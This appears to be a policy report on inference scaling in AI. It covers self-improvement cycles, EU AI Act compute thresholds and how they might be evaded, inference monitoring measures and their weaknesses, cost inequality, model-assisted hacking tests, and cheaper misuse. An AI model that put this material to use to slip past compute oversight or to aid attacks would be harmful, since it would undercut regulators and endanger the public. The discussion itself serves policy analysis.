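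DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each cycle, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves before each turn. DeepMind then trained the program's network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, which improved the next search. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. Without search, it still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional, because the network had learned much of what the search provided.

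Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so better play is easy to identify. Ord warns that the process may level off quickly in language models or work only in fields such as math and programming. In October 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had used the full cycle successfully with a language model.

Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious threat, although his evidence is indirect. The trend toward smaller models makes text cheaper to generate, and the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks fell about 73-fold per year. That estimate is uncertain, and averaging the data another way, without one outlier, gives 27-fold. These trends make it easier to produce training data, but they don't show that companies are running the full cycle.

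Whether a developer could evade a threshold this way depends on which computation the rule counts. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a dense 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, or 10²⁴ FLOPs in total, a tenth of the EU threshold. Ord expects the EU to count computation that a developer spends on producing training data, so a large program of this kind would probably exceed the threshold. A rule that counted only the final training run would exclude the computation spent on producing the data.

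Ord's main worry about this route is secrecy. He reads the EU AI Act as requiring oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the Act does cover internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the obligations would apply to inference.

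### Possible changes to the rules

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both want to keep training thresholds. The most capable systems still tend to use a lot of both training and inference, so a threshold can identify many of the models that need testing. Those tests should include realistic inference budgets.

Ord also considers a lower threshold for reasoning models. A rule might cover any model with 10²⁶ FLOPs of pre-training, and any model with 10²⁴ that is further trained to use large amounts of inference. This would cover more of the models that concern him, but the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less clear. Regulators could instead set thresholds for capability, measured with a large inference budget, but they would again face the problem of choosing a budget for evaluations.

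Another option is to regulate inference itself. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of it. Ansari examined 20 measures for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. The measures might still be evaded, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a government with advanced technical abilities.

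Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A large training run usually occupies one data center for a long time, while a company can divide inference among many sites and providers. Monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems, and no provider can monitor people who run open models on their own machines.

### Who can afford the best results

If accuracy depends on spending per question, people with more money can get better answers from the same model. For a few years, a $20 subscription bought roughly the same model the richest customers used. In a May 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. He thought that era was over because OpenAI was introducing a tier that cost ten times as much.

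Falling prices reduce this inequality but don't remove it. Suppose accuracy rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in spending, as on the invented line, and the price of a given score falls 13-fold per year, as Roodman and Bye estimated. A user with a tenth of a richer user's budget would stay ten points behind, but would reach the richer user's current accuracy in about 11 months. A user with a hundredth of the budget would need nearly two years. The gap almost disappears on tasks where accuracy is already close to 100%.

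Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview kept getting better results in AISI's hacking tests as the budget grew. Drew Breunig argues from these results that if a model keeps finding weaknesses for as long as someone pays, defenders have to spend more tokens finding them than attackers spend exploiting them (discussed in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). Cheaper tokens help both sides. A small organization may still be unable to afford a search that a criminal group can pay for, although everyone who uses the same software could share the cost of checking it.

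Cheaper inference also makes dangerous uses more affordable. AISI warns that a capability too expensive for most people today may become accessible later. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the average run in its March tests would go from $10 to less than a dollar. Running AISI's simulated attacks also took no special technical skill, so using a larger token budget mainly required money.

High inference costs have mixed effects on the risks from models that anyone can download or that someone steals. Ord notes that whoever has the weights must still pay for the computation, so a company that wanted to serve millions of customers would gain less from stealing them. But someone who needed only a few answers, such as information for obtaining a biological weapon, could spend a large budget on those, so more models would be capable enough for that purpose.

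Independent evaluators have limited budgets too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. A single run of one benchmark with a leading model can cost $2,829. Developers and governments can afford large tests more easily than most universities, which makes their results harder for outsiders to check.

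Forecasting from shorter runs may reduce the number of tokens an evaluation needs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes an evaluation with 107 tasks, five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens for each model. A statistical model fitted to 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. It was much harder to predict which new tasks a newer model could solve, which is what safety evaluators most need to know.
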